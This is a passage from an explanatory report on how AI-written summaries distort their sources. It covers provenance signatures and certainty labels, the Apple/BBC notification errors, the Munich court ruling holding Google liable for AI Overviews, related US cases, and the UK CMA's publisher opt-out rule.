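A draft can also match its source perfectly when the source is out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell that a newer document had replaced the one cited. The researchers gave the judges the documents and a record of replacements with some entries deleted. Where entries were missing, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention a problem. Labelling the record as incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their false alarms.

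### Labels for certainty

A system could also label each statement by how well the source supports it. *SemanticCite* (2025) uses categories such as "supported", "partially supported" and "unsupported". One of its examples of partial support is the claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% lower risk of cardiovascular disease, where the source reads "up to 50% in some studies". *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores from 0 to 1 how far a claim exaggerates its evidence.

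Labels such as "partially supported" and "low certainty" are meant to flag lost hedges and overstated claims, which an ordinary link doesn't do. But "partially supported" doesn't identify which part of the statement to doubt. "Low certainty" could mean that the scientists were unsure, that the model had low confidence in its output, or that the summary matches its source poorly. A faithful summary of a speculative study needs a label that warns readers about the evidence without suggesting that the summary is inaccurate.

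People often disagree about how certain a text sounds, so some certainty labels would be debatable. Labeling each statement also can't reveal statements the AI left out. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether such labels give readers of AI answers more accurate beliefs. Telling the model to preserve the source's certainty reduced distortion in Belem and colleagues' tests, and it at least doesn't depend on readers noticing a label.

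### What a digital signature protects

A provenance record can come from the publisher instead of from the AI that relays the text. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. For a news article, it works roughly like this:

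1. The publisher's software writes a record, called a manifest, which can include who made the article, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the article's exact contents, and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to the publisher.
4. A reader's software checks the signature, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

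If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the manifest and that nobody has since changed it or the protected part of the article. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that the protected part may not be the whole file, because the standard allows parts of the file to be excluded from the check.

A valid signature doesn't make an article true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a manifest can have a valid signature and still falsely name a human as the author of an AI-generated picture. C2PA defines authenticity in terms of facts that nobody has tampered with, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

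The signature is no longer valid after a paraphrase because changing a single bit of the content changes its hash, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) points out. If a summarizer turns "may reduce" into "reduces", the new text won't match the publisher's manifest. But neither will a faithful paraphrase, or the original sentence with an extra comma. Every summary produces a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the meaning changed.

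Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard allows a manifest to be stored in plain text as invisible characters. According to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting. But a language model writes new text, so it would normally omit them. The Unicode Consortium's *embedded metadata in plain text* argues that this use of the characters violates the Unicode standard.

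Publishers don't have to use Content Credentials, and screenshots and most uploads remove them. A missing manifest therefore tells a reader very little.

### Records that agents could pass on

An AI company could sign its summaries. C2PA already lets the maker of a new file list its sources as "ingredients", along with their provenance records, which creates a chain back to the originals. A reader could then check which company signed the summary and which version of an article it listed as a source.

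A provenance record could reveal that an AI credited the wrong publisher or that an article changed after the AI read it. If the company's software automatically recorded every page it gave the model, the record could also be more reliable than a link the model chose. But it would still not show which of those pages the model used.

In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose Agent Text Markup Language, a format for web pages that AI agents would read. Signed records would show where the content came from, what it was derived from and, on a four-level scale, how closely a person had supervised it. The researchers worry that agents will increasingly write from text that other agents wrote. With such a record, an agent could skip the intermediate versions and return to the original, which the models in the relay experiments could not do.

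The proposal would need support from websites and AI companies, and similar efforts have had mixed results. Finder and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is now used across the industry. But NLWeb, Microsoft's system for making websites easier for agents to query, has not caught on. Many sites have an llms.txt file, which lists useful pages for AI systems, but only one in three agents that read it then open a page on the list. A single origin record could also be misleading for a page that mixes text from several companies.

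Even a complete record of origin and derivation wouldn't preserve the source's meaning. It could trace a hypothetical notification, "New drug stops asthma attacks", through every step back to the trial report without showing that the drug was only "associated with" fewer attacks. To show that, the record would also have to include the original sentence, or at least its hedge, the group of patients and the length of the trial. A later agent could then check its draft against these details instead of relying on the previous summary. However, if a model filled in the details incorrectly, the signature would still be valid and every later agent would receive the mistake.

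## What can publishers, courts and regulators do about distorted summaries?

A provenance record can show where a summary came from, but it can't make a company correct the summary. Publishers and people harmed by false answers have therefore tried complaints, lawsuits and opt-outs. These work best against plain falsehoods about an identifiable person or organization. In the constructed search answer about asthma, the health ministry could object that it never reported the result. The answer also changed "was associated with" to "cut", which may matter more to a patient, but no particular person or organization is in a position to object to that change.

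### False headlines under the BBC's name

In December 2024, Apple's AI combined three BBC headlines into one iPhone notification. It included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the notification carried its name. The rest of the notification was accurate.

The BBC complained, and more errors followed in January. One summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had not yet played the final. Another wrongly said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

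Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In mid-January 2025, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back that September with iOS 26, letting users choose whether to switch them on for news and warning that summarizing could change a headline's meaning.

The complaint succeeded because the errors were easy to prove and embarrassing for both companies. A missing "may" would probably not have led to a suspension. The new warning covers changes like that, but it doesn't identify which headlines have changed.

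### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The most important court decision so far concerns a Munich publisher of books and magazines about technology and history. When someone typed the name of its online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, AI Overviews for that search contained the answer "yes" and, among other accusations, the claim that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention the publisher.

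The publisher and its subsidiary emailed Google a legal warning on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information, so it was liable only if it ignored a report of an obvious violation. German courts apply roughly that rule to ordinary search results, reasoning that a search engine can't investigate every page it links to and that people couldn't use the internet without one.

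The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an AI Overview. Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and people can use the web without overviews. The overview also had its own wording and structure, from the opening "yes" to the advice at the end. Above all, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained, so the court treated it as Google's own statement. Otherwise, the publishers would have had little protection, because they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never published.

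Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is responsible for a self-contained headline even if nobody reads the article. The research on clicks supports the court, because most people who see an overview don't open any website.

The ruling is narrower than some of the news coverage suggested. The publishers had reported the problems to Google, so the court did not decide whether Google must also check overviews that nobody has reported. It issued a preliminary injunction and did not award damages. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused to limit the injunction to Germany, and it kept the injunction even though the overviews had disappeared, because Google's system could produce the same claims again.

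Google told Xpert.Digital that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). In an earlier statement to The Decoder, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

### Which claims the court banned

The court considered each claim separately. These are five of them, in shortened form:

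| Claim about the publishers | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with the dubious companies | Banned | It was a false statement of fact |
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Banned | It was an opinion, but it rested on false facts |
| They don't unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Banned | It harmed their reputation, and Google hadn't shown that it was true |
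| They work with a particular debt collector | Not banned | It wasn't damaging enough, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in dubious ways | Not banned | The overviews never said this, though readers might have concluded it |

The third row shows that the court was testing factuality, not faithfulness. Google had pointed to real customer reviews that complained about the publishers. The court replied that even if some claims came from reviews, that didn't make them true. A faithful summary of false reviews can therefore be unlawful. Attributing the complaints to individual customers, instead of stating them as facts, might have helped.

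The German rule on implied claims matters most for changes of emphasis. A court can ban a claim that a text only implies if the claim is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. An AI overview that listed a company's real faults but left out its strengths would probably be lawful, even if it gave readers a much worse impression of the company than the sources did.

The court gave AI-written opinions less protection than human ones because they express the result of an algorithm rather than a person's conviction. That could help a company challenge an unfair AI-written opinion of its business, but only if the opinion rests on false facts. It wouldn't help a reader whose AI overview overstated a medical study.

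Many answers that don't match their sources are still true, so a court has no reason to ban them. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, described in The Decoder, found that 91% of answers in overviews using Gemini 3 were correct, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of those correct answers.

### Other courts

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. AI Overviews had listed cheaper "scent twins" of a company's branded perfumes, with links to the sellers (SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026). The company accused Google of using its trademarks to promote imitations. The court disagreed, reasoning that users would see the overview as a search feature based on other websites, not as Google's own advertising.

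Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich court's view of Google as the author with the Berlin court's view of it as an intermediary. SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings can be reconciled, since the overviews in the Berlin case largely stuck to the search results and those in the Munich case went well beyond them. That seems the better reading, because the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using a trademark, not whether a damaging claim was true.

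If later courts also ask how far an overview departs from its sources, subtle distortions will mostly be hard to challenge, because an overview that drops one "may" stays much closer to its sources than the one in the Munich case did.

Plaintiffs in the United States generally also have to prove that the company was at fault, whereas the Munich court could order Google to stop without finding fault.

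In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary contained a fabricated accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The court's reasons included that ChatGPT warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. It also found that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. The Munich judges were much less willing to let Google rely on users' caution, though the overviews in their case carried no warning about errors.

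Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, brought a case closer to the Munich one when it sued Google in 2025. An AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The case had not reached trial by the end of that year. Like the publishers in Munich, both American plaintiffs complained of plainly false statements that named them.

### Opting out of AI answers

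A publisher that doesn't trust Google's summaries can try to keep its pages out of them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority made this a legal right on June 3, 2026. Under its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the training of Google's AI models. The rule covers answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google may not lower a site's position in ordinary results because its publisher has opted out.

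The first control, a switch for whole websites, arrived at about the same time. PPC Land reports that Google needs nine months to introduce a control for single pages. Google also doesn't have to remove content its models have already been trained on.

A publisher that opts out loses its place in the AI answer. TechYes' *Google search ai overviews uk cma publisher opt out* (2026) reports that sites that opt out entirely get no visits from Google's AI features. This may be a small loss, since people seldom click on the links inside overviews. But the publisher gains little in return, because Google can still put an overview based on other websites at the top of the page, where it draws clicks away from everyone's ordinary results. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation warned that publishers may feel unable to opt out for fear of losing visibility.

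An opt-out is a blunt remedy for distortion. It stops Google from misreporting a page by removing the page as a source, and the user may then get an answer based on a less careful account of the same story. It can work against subtle changes as well as plain falsehoods, since a publisher doesn't have to prove anything. But the publisher has to notice the change first. The figures Google must give publishers show how often their content appears in AI features and how often people click on it, but not how the AI reworded it.

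### What the regulators left out

The CMA's rule also requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach them. This could reduce the number of answers that credit the wrong publisher, but it would do less about answers that link to the right source and exaggerate what it says.

An earlier version of the plan would also have required figures on how factually accurate Google's AI answers are. Google objected that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers. The CMA dropped the requirement, partly because figures from Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage and couldn't be compared with figures for other services. Requiring the same figures from every company would solve that problem, but this rule applies only to Google. Google must still explain what it does to ensure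 and measure accuracy.

Some publishers also wanted a formal way to request corrections. The CMA decided this would be too burdensome, since Google's index covers several billion websites. It noted that users can already give an overview a thumbs down, which Google considers an effective way to find systematic problems. But readers are unlikely to report a missing hedge if they haven't seen the source.

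The European Commission's main investigation is about competition too. Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control* reports that publishers and advertisers complained about AI Overviews in both the UK and the EU in July 2025. That December, the Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is examining whether Google pays publishers fairly and whether they can refuse this use without losing their place in search. A decision against Google could give publishers more money or control, but it wouldn't by itself make the summaries more faithful.

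The EU's AI Act and data protection law were little help to the Munich publishers either. The court noted that the Act would at most have let them complain to a supervisory authority, and that the data protection law covers people, not companies.

### A standard for good answers

Broadcasters have tried to define what AI companies should aim for. In the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist of the BBC and the EBU set out four requirements for a good answer to a news question:

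- **Accuracy:** the facts and quotations are right, and the answer represents its sources correctly.
- **Context:** the answer includes the facts and viewpoints the user needs, and conveys how certain each statement is.
- **Opinion and fact:** the answer separates the two and attributes opinions to the right people.
- **Sourcing:** the answer links its main claims to suitable sources that support them.

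They also list 38 kinds of failure, with examples from the broadcasters' tests. Several are subtle distortions that a court would be unlikely to consider. For example, ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the total for "the UK and Europe". Perplexity presented surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor forbids it. Another kind of failure is an answer that sounds more confident than the facts allow.

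The toolkit therefore covers changes of emphasis and certainty better than the court rulings or the CMA's rule do, but AI companies are free to ignore it. Its standard is the level of certainty that the facts warrant, which may differ from the source's. When the two differ, the best answer would probably report the source's claim and flag the problem, as with the newspaper's wrong date for the bridge.
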